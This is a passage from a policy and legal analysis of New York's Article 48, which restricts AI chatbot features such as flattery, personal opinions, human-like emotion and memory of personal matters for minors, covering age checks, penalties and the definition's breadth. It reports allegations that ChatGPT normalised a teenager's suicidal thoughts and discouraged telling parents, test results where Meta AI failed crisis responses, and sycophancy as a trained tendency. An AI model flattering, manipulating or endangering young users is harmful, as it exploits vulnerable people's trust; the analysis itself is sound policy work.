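The rules on harmful content require the least change, because developers already train assistants to refuse most requests for it. The word "facilitate" could still cover some useful answers. If a seventeen-year-old asks how long she must wait after two beers before driving, a correct answer may keep her off the road, but someone could argue that it facilitates unlawful drinking. The rule on sexual content is less likely to catch useful answers. It takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal statute on child sexual abuse imagery, which focuses on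 graphic depictions, so it should not prohibit an explanation of contraception.

Everyday courtesy is harder to reconcile with the rules on personhood. An assistant that writes "I'm sorry to hear that" or "I'd be happy to help" literally suggests that it experiences human emotions. The attorney general is unlikely to bring a case over a stock phrase, but the article has no exception for one. Role-play raises a more serious problem. If a student asks ChatGPT to play Lady Macbeth in an interview for a class, ChatGPT must present itself as a fictional human being, and paragraph (a) expressly mentions fictional characters. If she asks it to play a strict Latin teacher instead, ChatGPT may imply that it has an authority role.

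Even sympathy can exceed what paragraph (e) allows. Brinsa imagines a study assistant that acknowledges an assignment is frustrating when the student never said she was frustrated. This acknowledgment is arguably unprompted content about her emotions.

The wording of the flattery feature changed most. The January print covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The signed text has no such condition, and Popular AI raises the question of whether an assistant may still tell a child "That's a smart question".

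The ordinary meaning of the words helps operators somewhat. Flattery usually means insincere or excessive praise, so telling a student that her second paragraph is clear is not flattery if the paragraph is clear. Sycophancy, in AI research, is a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. This tendency is hard to remove completely because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. An operator can instruct ChatGPT not to praise users excessively, but it cannot be sure that ChatGPT will never call a mediocre poem wonderful.

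The rule on opinions applies even when a user asks for one, because it covers "prompted or unprompted outputs". But it restricts only outputs "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, so ChatGPT could give the same advice without claiming a preference of its own. If a student asks which of two openings is better, it could reply that the second states the argument sooner, instead of saying "I prefer the second".

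Engagement matters less than the public debate suggests. Many assistants end a reply by offering to do more, such as turning a summary into a quiz. The offer may prolong the conversation, but paragraph (k) applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo describes a more manipulative technique, in which a chatbot simulates sadness when a young user stops using it. Paragraph (c) would restrict this as an emotional appeal, and paragraph (a) would restrict it as a show of human feeling.

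### "I'm proud of you for telling me that"

The Future of Privacy Forum tested some of these rules on examples in *Back in the Chat*, its comparison of the new California and New York laws. In one, which Brinsa relays, a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The forum says this could be encouragement or prohibited flattery.

Suppose the child is thirteen and has just written that her classmates are bullying her. The case for calling the sentence flattery is weak, since the praise is modest and she has done something difficult. The sentence falls more clearly under paragraph (a), because it claims pride, which is a human emotion. The attorney general could add that it implies a personal relationship, since people tend to be proud of those they have some tie to.

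ChatGPT could instead write that speaking up took courage and that a parent or teacher can help. This keeps most of the encouragement without claiming a feeling. Rewording like this can solve many problems under Article 48, but the operator has to train or instruct the model to do it reliably across millions of conversations.

### The peanut allergy

Rewording helps much less with the forum's other example, in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. Paragraph (f) may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier disclosure to warn her.

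The example fits the text closely because an allergy is information about physical health, and the chatbot acquired it from the user more than twelve hours earlier. Paragraph (f) makes no exception for safety and does not depend on the operator's motive, so it covers a warning about peanuts as well as an attempt to exploit something the user confided.

ChatGPT could still warn her that the bar contains peanuts and is dangerous for anyone with a peanut allergy, because that warning uses nothing she disclosed the day before. It could also ask whether she has any allergies, since the restriction on unprompted questions covers emotions but not health. Both measures work only if ChatGPT considers allergies without a reminder. If she asks whether the bar is a good snack before football, it might discuss only sugar and energy.

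An operator might also let a parent record an allergy in a separate settings page. The operator could then use that information indefinitely, because paragraph (f) covers only information "acquired from the user". This reading seems sound if the parent enters the information as someone other than the user, but the page would not help a child whose parents never open the settings.

The same rule has more serious consequences when the disclosure concerns suicide. If a boy writes on Monday that he has thought about killing himself, and on Tuesday asks how many tablets are in a packet of painkillers, the Monday message suggests why he is asking. Paragraph (f) appears to forbid ChatGPT from using that message. The operator could respond cautiously to every such question from unchecked users, but it would then withhold harmless information from many people to protect a few.

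### Twelve hours or a previous session

Paragraph (f) joins its two limits on personal information with "or", so ChatGPT may use the information only if it is less than twelve hours old and comes from the current session. For example, ChatGPT could not use something a user said ten minutes earlier in a different session.

Article 48 does not define a session. Suppose a student tells ChatGPT at six in the evening that she has dyslexia, then opens a new chat at seven to work on another essay. If each chat is a session, ChatGPT may no longer adapt its explanations to her dyslexia in the second chat. If a session lasts until she logs out or closes the app, ChatGPT may keep adapting them until six the next morning.

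The twelve-hour limit slightly supports treating each chat as a session. It has an effect only when a session lasts more than twelve hours, and while few people keep an app open that long, many return to the same chat for days. But many services also keep users logged in for weeks, so the limit would make sense if a session were defined by login too. Article 47 has a similar gap. It requires reminders during long interactions but, as Davis Polk points out, does not specify when an interaction ends.

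The phrase "matters personal to the user" is unclear. It surely includes a parents' divorce and probably excludes a preference for metric units, but an exam on Friday might or might not count. An operator that wants its assistant to keep remembering harmless facts needs a filter to separate them from personal matters, and any mistake may be a violation.

Paragraph (f) of the bill restricts using minors' information, not storing it, although Bloomberg Government described the bill as forbidding platforms to "retain minor users' data." OpenAI could keep an old chat for the student to reread, but if she typed a new message in it, OpenAI would have to remove the old personal details from what the model receives. Deleting everything older than twelve hours would be simpler and safer, but ChatGPT would then lose access to the essay she has been revising all week and to the information that she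 has dyslexia.

### Who gets the restricted version

Section 1801(1) makes it unlawful to provide the features to a covered user unless two conditions hold:

- the user "is not a covered minor";
- the operator has used a permitted method "to determine that the covered user is not a covered minor".

Because "and" joins the conditions, failing either one makes the features unlawful, so an operator gains nothing by avoiding the question of age. The table applies the rule to four users in New York.

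| User | Is she a covered minor? | Has the operator used a permitted method? | May it provide the features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifteen-year-old whose age OpenAI knows | Yes | Irrelevant | No |
| A user of any age whom OpenAI has not checked | No, because OpenAI does not know that she is a minor | No | No |
| A forty-year-old who has passed a permitted check | No | Yes | Yes |
| A forty-year-old who has only ticked a box saying she is an adult | No | No, because an operator may not accept a user's word that she is an adult | No |

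Brinsa writes that every user "gets the child's version until proven an adult". The legislature was trying to protect children, but a forty-year-old who has only ticked a box to confirm her age is in the same legal position as a user whose age hasn't been checked. If she told ChatGPT about her insomnia last week, ChatGPT may not use that when she asks about coffee today. She can restore the restricted features by proving her age.

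OpenAI could check everyone in New York, give everyone there the restricted version, or make the restricted version the default and check only users who want more. The last option seems the most attractive commercially, because it keeps casual users who would leave if asked for a selfie before getting an answer to a simple question. OpenAI would also need to know who is in New York, since the article covers only users physically in the state.

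### Determining that someone is not a "covered minor"

The second condition has a drafting problem. A "covered minor" is a user whom the operator actually knows to be under eighteen, so the condition, read literally, requires the operator to determine that it does not know the user to be a minor. If OpenAI's records contained nothing about a user's age, it could claim to have made that determination by checking them, without learning anything about the user.

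On that reading, the second condition would add almost nothing to the first, and the age-checking rules would have no purpose. Section 1804 supports a more sensible reading, because it refers to a determination of the user's "minor or adult status", which is a fact about the user rather than about what the operator knows. A court would very probably read "covered minor" in the second condition as "minor". Fox Rothschild likewise concludes that the law in effect requires operators to carry out age assurance, despite the words "actual knowledge".

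The phrase still affects what happens after a check. If a sixteen-year-old passes the check with her older sister's driving licence, OpenAI does not actually know that she is a minor and has used a permitted method, so it may lawfully give her the features. The article penalises operators for skipping the check, but not for being deceived by a user if the method reasonably guards against such deception.

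If she later writes that she is in tenth grade and a human moderator reads the message, OpenAI would probably then have actual knowledge that she is a minor. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have that knowledge if only its software had processed the message. A cautious operator would have its software look for such statements and return the user to the restricted version, although adults who write stories about teenagers would sometimes lose the features too.

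### How operators may check age

The permitted methods for checking users' ages come mainly from another statute, the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act (Article 45 of the General Business Law), which restricts social media feeds that rank posts by a user's past behaviour. Governor Hochul signed it in 2024, and the attorney general spent two years writing the age-checking rules.

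James's office released the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Article 48 therefore starts 24 days before the rules it relies on. On 24 November, Alajaji (2026), in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, still expected the rules to arrive in the new year.

Section 1804 sets a temporary standard to fill the gap. An operator must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps as little information as reasonably possible. The operator may accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must also offer more than one method, including one that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

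The Article 45 rules should replace the temporary standard from 25 January. The text leaves some doubt, because the temporary standard applies "to the extent" that those rules or the attorney general's rules under Article 48 are not in effect, and she may not have written any under Article 48 by then. The most natural reading is that section 1804 only fills gaps, so an operator should follow the Article 45 rules once they take effect.

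PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026) reports that social media sites will have to verify the ages of users who say they are over seventeen. The methods include checking government identification, analysing an image or video, and cross-checking an email address and phone number. Vielkind's *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (2026) adds that large platforms must use third-party systems and that users do not have to show government documents.

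Andy Lulham, an executive at the verification company Verifymy, told Vielkind that his firm checks people's ages by looking at where they have used their email addresses. If a mortgage provider or credit card company has an address on file, its owner is probably an adult. The firm does not read the emails. This method presumably works better for a homeowner than for a nineteen-year-old student with few accounts, who may have to scan her face instead.

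The attorney general wrote these rules for social media, and their application to chatbots is partly untested. A chat service may know much less about a new user than a social network does, since people can use some assistants without opening an account. *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* (Winecoff, 2026) argues that protections for young people depend in part on how companies decide who qualifies for them. This matters even more under Article 48, which withholds the features from everyone the company has not checked.

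Operators must delete the information they collect for an age check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it, and they may not use it for anything else. If OpenAI also had to delete the result, it would need to check the same adult on every visit. The better reading is that OpenAI must delete the selfie or identity document but may record that the user passed.

A parent can consent to an addictive feed under the SAFE for Kids Act, but Article 48 gives parents no power to approve any of the twelve features. A mother cannot, for example, give ChatGPT permission to remember and use what her son told it about his peanut allergy. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, favours giving parents control and praises a bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would let them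 set time limits and adjust privacy settings for their children's chatbots.

### What companies already do about minors

The largest companies introduced the measures described here to separate teenagers from adults before Hochul signed Article 48. The measures differ considerably in which users they admit and what they restrict.

OpenAI allows users aged thirteen and over. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link to a teenager's account and switch off memory. In January 2026 it began using account activity and behaviour to estimate whether a ChatGPT user was under eighteen. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version could correct this by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company.

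This system is fairly close to what Article 48 requires, but it may not be enough. An estimate that someone is an adult could count as a reasonable method under the temporary standard, but the attorney general may insist on a third-party check once the Article 45 rules apply. The teenage version also mainly limited material such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. Those limits resemble Article 48's rules on harmful content more than its rules on opinions, flattery and memory.

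Anthropic has required Claude users to be at least eighteen and has closed accounts it identified as belonging to minors, but that policy does not exempt it from Article 48. If Anthropic relies on new users to confirm that they are adults, which is not a permitted method, it must withhold the features from them in New York even if they are all adults.

Google lets teenagers use Gemini and, in 2025, began letting children under thirteen use it through Family Link, its parental supervision system. When a parent sets up a child's Family Link account, Google learns the child's age and so has actual knowledge that the child is a minor. Also in 2025, Google began testing software in the United States that estimated users' ages from their activity.

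Meta and Character.AI mainly restricted teenagers' use of characters. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters but let them keep using the Meta AI assistant. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-eighteens in November 2025 and introduced age checks to support this. Article 48 does not distinguish between characters and assistants as Meta did, so Meta must withhold the twelve features from teenagers in both. A multistate settlement that Winecoff describes also requires Meta to build a detailed age-assurance system for its social networks, and Meta may be able to use much of that work for the assistant.

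### The price of a violation

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 "per violation", but Article 48 does not specify what counts as one violation. Suppose that in one month OpenAI gives 10,000 unchecked New Yorkers thirty replies each, and that every reply contains both flattery and a personal opinion. The maximum penalty would be $250 million if each user counts as one violation, $7.5 billion if each reply does, and $15 billion if the flattery and the opinion in each reply count separately.

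| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each unsafe feature in the product | 2 | $50,000 |
| Each user | 10,000 | $250 million |
| Each feature provided to each user | 20,000 | $500 million |
| Each reply | 300,000 | $7.5 billion |
| Each feature in each reply | 600,000 | $15 billion |

Counting violations by user, or by feature and user, fits the text best. Section 1801 forbids an operator to provide "unsafe AI companion features to a covered user", with "user" in the singular, and section 1800(8) treats replies as what a feature generates. On that reading, a reply is evidence of a violation rather than a separate violation. The attorney general could still argue that OpenAI provides the feature again each time it sends such a reply. The penalty figures are maximums, and a court could impose much less.

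Other laws avoid some of this uncertainty. The neighbouring Article 47 allows penalties of up to $15,000 per day, according to Davis Polk, so a 30-day violation would cost at most $450,000 if the court counted only the days. California's Adam's Law sets penalties per affected child. New York's drafters did not adopt Article 47's per-day wording.

It is also unclear whether a single bad reply is enough for liability. The features are unsafe if they generate the listed outputs "at any point" during an interaction, and Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum sees a risk of liability for one unexpected output. An operator could answer that the article regulates "design features" and that it did not design a rare mistake. This argument is reasonable, but it weakens as the product grows. If ChatGPT sent five million replies a day to unchecked New Yorkers and one in 10,000 flattered the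 user, there would be 500 flattering replies a day. By then OpenAI would know about the pattern and would have difficulty calling those replies unexpected.

The attorney general's other remedies may concern an operator more than the penalty. She can sue when a company is only "about to" break the law and can ask for a preliminary order, which could force OpenAI to change ChatGPT in New York before a trial. She can also recover damages that a violation caused "directly or indirectly" and seek the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Article 48 does not generally forbid operators to collect conversations, so the destruction remedy seems more likely to matter if, for example, a company trained a model on selfies from age checks.

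The January print would have let an injured user sue for actual and punitive damages, the company's gains from the violation, and legal fees. If she harmed herself after a chatbot encouraged her to, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Causation is often the hardest part of such a case to prove, because a distressed teenager usually has other troubles too.

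Gonzalez promoted the right to sue when she introduced the bill (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*). The Business Council (2026) objected in May that private suits with punitive damages would create "unquantifiable litigation risk" and discourage useful products. Print A removed the right, which matters a great deal for the rules on flattery and opinion because thousands of users might otherwise have tested the meaning of those rules in court. The attorney general can choose not to act against a chatbot for saying "great question" and instead pursue one that told a child to keep secrets from her parents.

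## The case for and against so broad a definition

Supporters of Article 48 wanted it to cover ChatGPT because they believed that a child can come to rely on a homework assistant as she might on a virtual friend. Business groups replied that the same definition covers tutors, coding assistants and other tools that pose little danger. The supporters' case, as it emerges from Common Sense Media's fact sheet and the sponsors' statements, has three premises and a conclusion:

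1. Children form attachments to general-purpose assistants as well as to companion products.
2. The harm comes from how a chatbot behaves toward a child, however its operator sells it.
3. If coverage depends on a product's purpose, companies can escape the law by describing the product differently.
4. The law should therefore cover any system that can behave in the harmful ways.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that covering harmless tools along with dangerous ones does little harm. Most of the industry's objections are to that assumption.

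### Attachment to assistants

Supporters most often cite figures from a Common Sense Media survey of teenagers aged 13 to 17. Yanes reported that the survey found 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The governor's office cited both numbers when Hochul signed the bill. Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, described the polling as nationally representative in testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025).

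It is unclear how much of this use involved assistants like ChatGPT. Torney's testimony counts a general-purpose chatbot as an AI companion when people use it for emotional or mental health support. Common Sense Media's fact sheet for New York legislators, *Advanced AI Chatbots*, treats the two as separate. It reports the survey's findings on AI companions, then adds that "even more use general-purpose advanced chatbots". A girl who tells ChatGPT about a panic attack is using an AI companion by Torney's definition but not by the fact sheet's. The 72% could include many teenagers who had used only ChatGPT, or hardly any, depending on how respondents understood "AI companion".

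Trying a product once also doesn't show that someone is attached to it. More relevantly, the fact sheet reports that one in three found their conversations with AI companions as satisfying as those with real-life friends. About as many reported feeling uncomfortable with something a chatbot did. Both findings suggest that teenagers take these conversations seriously, but it is again unclear which products they had in mind.

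The RAND study of chatbot use among people aged 12 to 21 is better evidence on assistants, because its examples included ChatGPT and Gemini. But it includes young adults whom Article 48 does not protect. It also measures advice-seeking, and a boy who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam may not think of it as a friend.

These surveys make it very likely that a substantial number of minors discuss their feelings with general-purpose assistants, but they are much weaker evidence of how many come to depend on one. To settle that, researchers would have to study assistants separately from companion apps and follow the same teenagers for months to see whether those who began with schoolwork later relied on the assistant for comfort. Supporters can still make their case if dependence is uncommon. If one in a hundred teenagers became dependent on an assistant that most teenagers use, they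 could still outnumber those who depend on a niche companion app.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine is the supporters' main example of a child who moved from schoolwork to confiding in a chatbot. Torney says Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, asked it about college majors and careers, and gradually turned to it for emotional support and questions about the meaning of life. He then confided in it repeatedly while in crisis. Gioino reports that his parents' lawsuit alleges ChatGPT brought up suicide many times more often than he did and normalised his suicidal thoughts.

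The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make wider allegations under their consumer protection laws. Gioino reports that Iowa alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT presses teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI pointed to its existing protections for children and said it would keep improving the model. Common Sense Media's fact sheet also refers legislative staff to seven other suits against the company.

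These are allegations, and a complaint presents the evidence that favours the person who filed it. If true, they show that a child can suffer grave harm from a product that nobody sold to him as a companion, but not how often this happens among ChatGPT's users.

The suits also fit Article 48 unevenly. Arizona's claim about keeping things from parents closely matches the article's restriction on encouraging secrecy. Iowa's claim about medical advice has little to do with companionship, and most of the twelve features would not address it. An assistant can tell a fifteen-year-old the wrong dose of a medicine without flattering her, remembering her or adopting a personal tone. The suits therefore support regulating general-purpose assistants more clearly than they support doing so through a list of companion-like behaviours.

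### Behaviour and marketing

Common Sense Media, working with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, tested whether mainstream chatbots behave dangerously toward children. Testers used accounts that appeared to belong to teenagers and raised subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations that clearly involved suicide or self-harm, according to results published in August 2025. In another test, when a supposed fourteen-year-old described severe dieting and heavy exercise, Meta AI recommended weight-loss influencers.

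The tests covered Meta's AI characters as well as its assistant, so the one-in-five figure does not apply to the assistant alone. The testers were also looking for failures, and Meta has repeatedly said that it fixed the problems they found. Even so, the results are useful here because Meta AI comes with Instagram and WhatsApp, so teenagers can come across it without seeking out a virtual friend.

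Torney offered a technical reason to expect similar failures in different products. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. He said a very long conversation can push the safety instructions out of the model's working memory, which weakens the safeguards. If he is right, an assistant and a virtual boyfriend built on the same model share this weakness, whatever their companies call them.

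The supporters' premise is weaker if it means that branding makes no difference. An app that advertises a girlfriend attracts people who want one, and its developer has a commercial reason to make it hard for them to leave. Most people open ChatGPT to get something done. Torney himself argued that AI companions are especially dangerous because their developers design them to create attachment and keep people engaged. Common Sense Media's fact sheet claims only that general-purpose chatbots can cause "the same types of harm", which could be true even if they cause it much less often per user.

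Article 48 does not follow the premise consistently either. Its exemptions depend on the operator's purpose in offering a chatbot, so the legislature evidently thought purpose was a reasonable guide to risk in some settings.

### Relabelling

Companies have an incentive to keep their main products outside chatbot laws. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products. Lobbying over a law's wording differs from relabelling a product after the law passes, but both would exploit a definition that depends on purpose.

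Relabelling would not always work, though. The maker of a virtual girlfriend would lose most of its customers if it advertised the product as office software, and a regulator could compare the advertisements with the company's internal design documents. Relabelling is a greater danger with an assistant that has a warm manner and a good memory, because its operator can truthfully say that people use it for work.

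The Raine case points to a more serious problem with purpose tests. If OpenAI sincerely designed ChatGPT to answer questions but a lonely boy made it his confidant, an honest description of the product's purpose would leave him unprotected. Common Sense Media had this in mind when it welcomed the bill's passage in June and warned of chatbots that "quickly turn from being a homework helper" into something harmful. Gonzalez took the same approach at the signing, where LaCasse reported her saying that the law puts guardrails on "how chatbots talk to children".

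Hochul's remarks that day sound more like a defence of a narrower law. She promised that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". But she also read from a letter by a mother whose son had died after long use of a chatbot, and a law limited to products sold as girlfriends might not have covered that chatbot.

The case against a purpose test is strong, but it gives weaker support to New York's particular definition, because a legislature can reject a purpose test and still require some sign of companionship. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet social needs, which probably covers ChatGPT and leaves out a chatbot that discusses only recipes. To justify covering the recipe chatbot too, supporters of New York's definition must argue that a simple definition is worth the burden it puts on harmless products.

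### Whether minors would lose useful tools

The Business Council of New York State predicted in a memorandum that the bill would in effect ban minors from essential tools and leave them behind their peers elsewhere. It was most concerned about pupils from poorer families who use AI in place of a private tutor, since families that can afford a human tutor would lose less without the software.

One reply is that the law restricts features but leaves the assistant available. A student can still ask ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, correct her French or test her on the causes of the First World War. The council was also commenting on a harsher draft, which the sponsors softened before the vote.

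The New York State Senate said the January bill would stop chatbots with unsafe features "from offering their services to minors." An operator can comply by removing the features or by keeping minors out, and which is cheaper will depend largely on how it handles age checks.

A company that wants people to use its assistant without proving their age must build a version without the twelve features for every New York user whose age it hasn't checked, including adults. Once that version exists, letting teenagers use it costs little more. A company that checks everyone's age before letting them in doesn't need a restricted version, and its simplest course is to turn minors away. The council's prediction is therefore more plausible for a specialised professional tool, whose users will accept an age check, than for ChatGPT, which depends on people being able to start typing at once.

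A small tutoring firm whose customers are children cannot exclude them and stay in business, so it has to offer them the restricted version or leave New York. It must pay to test for unintended flattery, and it risks a penalty if the tests miss any. A firm with 3,000 pupils cannot spread those costs over a vast number of users as OpenAI can. A definition this broad could therefore leave teenagers with fewer specialised tutors and the same large general-purpose assistants that are the subject of the lawsuits.

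Separately from the law, New York City paused generative AI for nearly 600,000 public school students on 2 September 2026 after parents organised against it, according to *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026). The pause does not address the council's argument, because Article 48 also applies at home. But if pupils use AI tutors less next year, that would be poor evidence of the law's effects unless researchers could separate them from the effects of the city's pause.

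Technology companies also predicted that a narrower bill would take away AI tutoring, Newsday reported, when California's legislature passed the youth chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill applied to systems that simulate a humanlike relationship by keeping personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions, which is close to Article 47's definition. If the industry expects to lose tutoring under that wording too, it objects to more than the breadth of New York's definition. However, the prediction was more plausible for the California bill, which could have kept minors from using a chatbot at all, than it is for restrictions on a list of features.

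### Tutoring and coding under the restrictions

The industry group Tech:NYC considers the law seriously flawed and warns that companies may have to limit homework help, tutoring and coding tools, according to Brinsa. The group has also raised First Amendment concerns. Stanciuc reported an industry group's warning in stronger terms, that the law could cut teenagers off from tutoring tools, which is different from restricting those tools. The milder prediction is certain to come true in one sense, because the law requires operators to restrict covered tools.

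The restrictions would affect coding assistants the least. A teenager building a game needs the assistant to remember her files and the bug she found on Tuesday, neither of which is personal. The assistant can tell her that one method is faster without claiming to have a favourite. The operator still has to check her age or prevent the assistant from flattering her, but the restrictions would hardly affect its help with code.

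Tutoring is harder because good teachers encourage their pupils and get to know them. In the table, the tutor has not established that its pupil is an adult.

| What the tutor does now | What the operator would have to change | What the pupil would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers which kinds of problem she gets wrong | Probably nothing, if it records only her schoolwork | Little |
| Remembers that she has dyslexia | Stop using this after twelve hours or in a new session | A good deal, unless she mentions it each time |
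| Tells her "I think you did a great job" | Describe what is right about the answer instead | Little for most pupils |
| Asks how she feels about her exam | Wait until she raises the subject | Some reassurance |
| Speaks as a character in a story she is writing | Avoid suggesting that the character is human or alive | Little in algebra, much more in drama |

The Business Council cites the compliment in the third row as an example of ordinary tutoring that the bill would prohibit. Rewording the compliment can solve this problem. "You chose the right formula and explained each step" is more informative, and a pupil can learn from it what to do again.

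CCIA raised a harder case when it defended special education tools that "use emotional engagement to motivate learners". Such a tool might warmly praise a child for each word he completes when he usually gives up after two. If that warmth keeps him reading, simply telling him the word is correct may not have the same effect. Supporters of the definition could answer that the warmth can also make a child treat software as a trusted friend. Both may be right, since behaviour that motivates one child may make another dependent. Article 48 does not let a parent or teacher decide which risk matters more for a particular pupil.

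Memory raises a similar conflict. In Common Sense Media's tests, Meta AI brought up suicide plans again in later conversations without being asked, which is a good reason to limit what a chatbot carries over. But a chatbot tutor that has no record of a pupil's dyslexia will give her long paragraphs each session until she mentions it. That takes only a sentence, yet the pupils who most need the adjustment may be embarrassed to ask for it or not think to.

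Opponents of the California bill mentioned programs that might detect early signs of dyslexia. Such a program might need to compare a child's reading over several weeks, and the attorney general might treat that record as health information from earlier sessions. Article 48 would probably not cover a test that scores a child reading aloud without conversing with her, so a developer could avoid the problem by building one. The definition would still hinder tutoring programs that try to notice the signs during ordinary lessons.

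A tutor can generally lose these features and still be useful to most pupils, so Tech:NYC's warning is overstated if it means that tutoring must disappear. Pupils with disabilities and those who need a lot of encouragement have the most to lose. The teachers' union New York State United Teachers did not share the industry's worry. In response to the signing, its president said that children deserve to learn and build human connections "without technology getting in the way", though the union has its own reasons to be unenthusiastic about automated tutors.

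### Duties that follow risk

Both business groups wanted the law to distinguish between products by risk. CCIA (2026) urged lawmakers in February to pursue "targeted, risk-based solutions", and the Business Council wrote that the definition "should match the actual risk". A risk test is more attractive than a purpose test because a regulator could treat ChatGPT as risky based on how teenagers use it, whatever OpenAI designed it to do.

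But someone has to measure the risk, and the operator has most of the evidence, including the conversation records that would show how many fifteen-year-olds talk to its assistant about self-harm. A regulator who waited for good outside studies might wait for years while children used the product. A broad definition avoids that delay by covering everything first, but it also includes some tools that careful research would have cleared.

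CCIA proposed protecting only children under 13, the age used in the federal law on children's online privacy. It argued that a sixteen-year-old researching a school project should encounter a wider range of material than a seven-year-old playing games. That is true, but Article 48 leaves research topics mostly unrestricted and instead restricts how the chatbot relates to the student. A limit of 13 would also have left Adam Raine, who was sixteen, and every teenager in the Common Sense Media survey unprotected. CCIA's stronger argument is that the article treats thirteen-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds identically, even though seventeen-year-olds can handle more.

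The association also pointed to the parental controls that its members already offer. These work only if parents know what their children are using. According to Torney, about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew about it. The Business Council suggested that an operator should not be liable if its chatbot clearly discloses that it is an AI. Disclosure helps a child who believes she is talking to a person, but it does much less for one who knows that ChatGPT is a program and trusts its advice anyway.

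CCIA warned that the bill could push minors toward foreign companion services beyond the reach of American law, and this objection is harder to dismiss. A teenager who finds ChatGPT suddenly cold might well look for a chatbot that tells her it loves her, and the attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from an anonymous developer abroad.

A narrow law could cause displacement too. If New York restricted only products sold as companions, a boy who lost his virtual friend could open ChatGPT and ask it to play the same role. Covering assistants closes that route, and their operators are large companies that the attorney general can find and sue. Neither side has shown which law would displace more users. The answer probably depends on how much of an assistant's ordinary friendliness the law removes, so it depends more on the rules about flattery, opinions and memory than on those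 about suicide and secrecy. A broad definition does little harm when it bars a tutoring or recipe chatbot from encouraging self-harm, which few people would oppose, but it does much more when it bars the tutoring chatbot from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia.

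## How the definition's reach could be narrowed

A court, the attorney general, the state legislature or Congress could reduce the number of chatbots that Article 48 affects, but none had done so by early December 2026. An amendment would be the surest way to take ChatGPT out of the definition. A constitutional challenge is more likely to remove some of the twelve unsafe features than to change the definition.

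### Reading "companion" back into the definition

OpenAI's best precedent for arguing that the word "companion" must limit the definition is Bond v. United States, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2014. Carol Anne Bond had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the treaty on chemical weapons. That law's definition of a chemical weapon covers almost any chemical that can harm people, unless someone holds it for a peaceful purpose. The Court refused to apply the law to Bond, partly because the ordinary meaning of a defined term can matter when the definition reaches far beyond it, and few people would call what she used a chemical weapon.

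Few people would call a recipe chatbot a companion either, but the main reason for the decision in Bond does not apply to New York's law. The Court was mainly concerned with the balance between the federal government and the states. It wanted a clear sign that Congress meant to take over the punishment of local assaults, which states normally handle. New York's legislature is not taking over another government's role when it regulates products that New Yorkers use.

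Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018) favours the attorney general. Paul Somers's employer fired him after he reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers. Most people would call him a whistleblower, but the federal law he sued under defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he had not done. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that courts must follow an explicit definition even if it differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

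Neither decision binds a New York court interpreting a New York statute, though a judge might find either persuasive. Under New York courts' own rule, a heading can help resolve an ambiguity but cannot limit clear text. The heading in the signed text refers to "unsafe AI companion features" (New York State Senate, 2026). An operator who relied on it would first have to find an ambiguity it could resolve. "Ongoing" and "adaptive" are ambiguous, but a heading that mentions companions does little to settle how long an exchange must last or what the replies must take into account. The heading is also newer than the definition, since an earlier New York State Senate print referred to "unsafe chatbot features" instead.

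The exemptions give the attorney general another argument. A bot that can discuss only bank accounts could hardly be a companion, so if the article covered only companions, the customer service exemption would have nothing to exempt. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. An operator could answer that legislators sometimes add needless exemptions to reassure people, and that Article 47 excludes customer service bots although its definition already requires a simulated relationship. This answer is weaker for Article 48, because its exemption applies only to bots that cannot discuss other topics, while Article 47's exclusion could apply to a support bot that also simulates friendship with customers.

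A court that wanted to read the definition narrowly would still need a test for which products count as companions. It could not use the test in Article 47, because the category is "not limited to" products that meet it. It could borrow California's test of whether a system can meet a user's social needs, but ChatGPT probably meets that test too. The narrow reading would therefore be more likely to exclude recipe chatbots and language tutors than to exclude ChatGPT.

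### What the attorney general can do by regulation

Section 1803 lets the attorney general write the rules "necessary to effectuate and enforce" Article 48. She could use this power to settle several doubts in operators' favour:

- whether a single AI answer above a list of search results is "ongoing";
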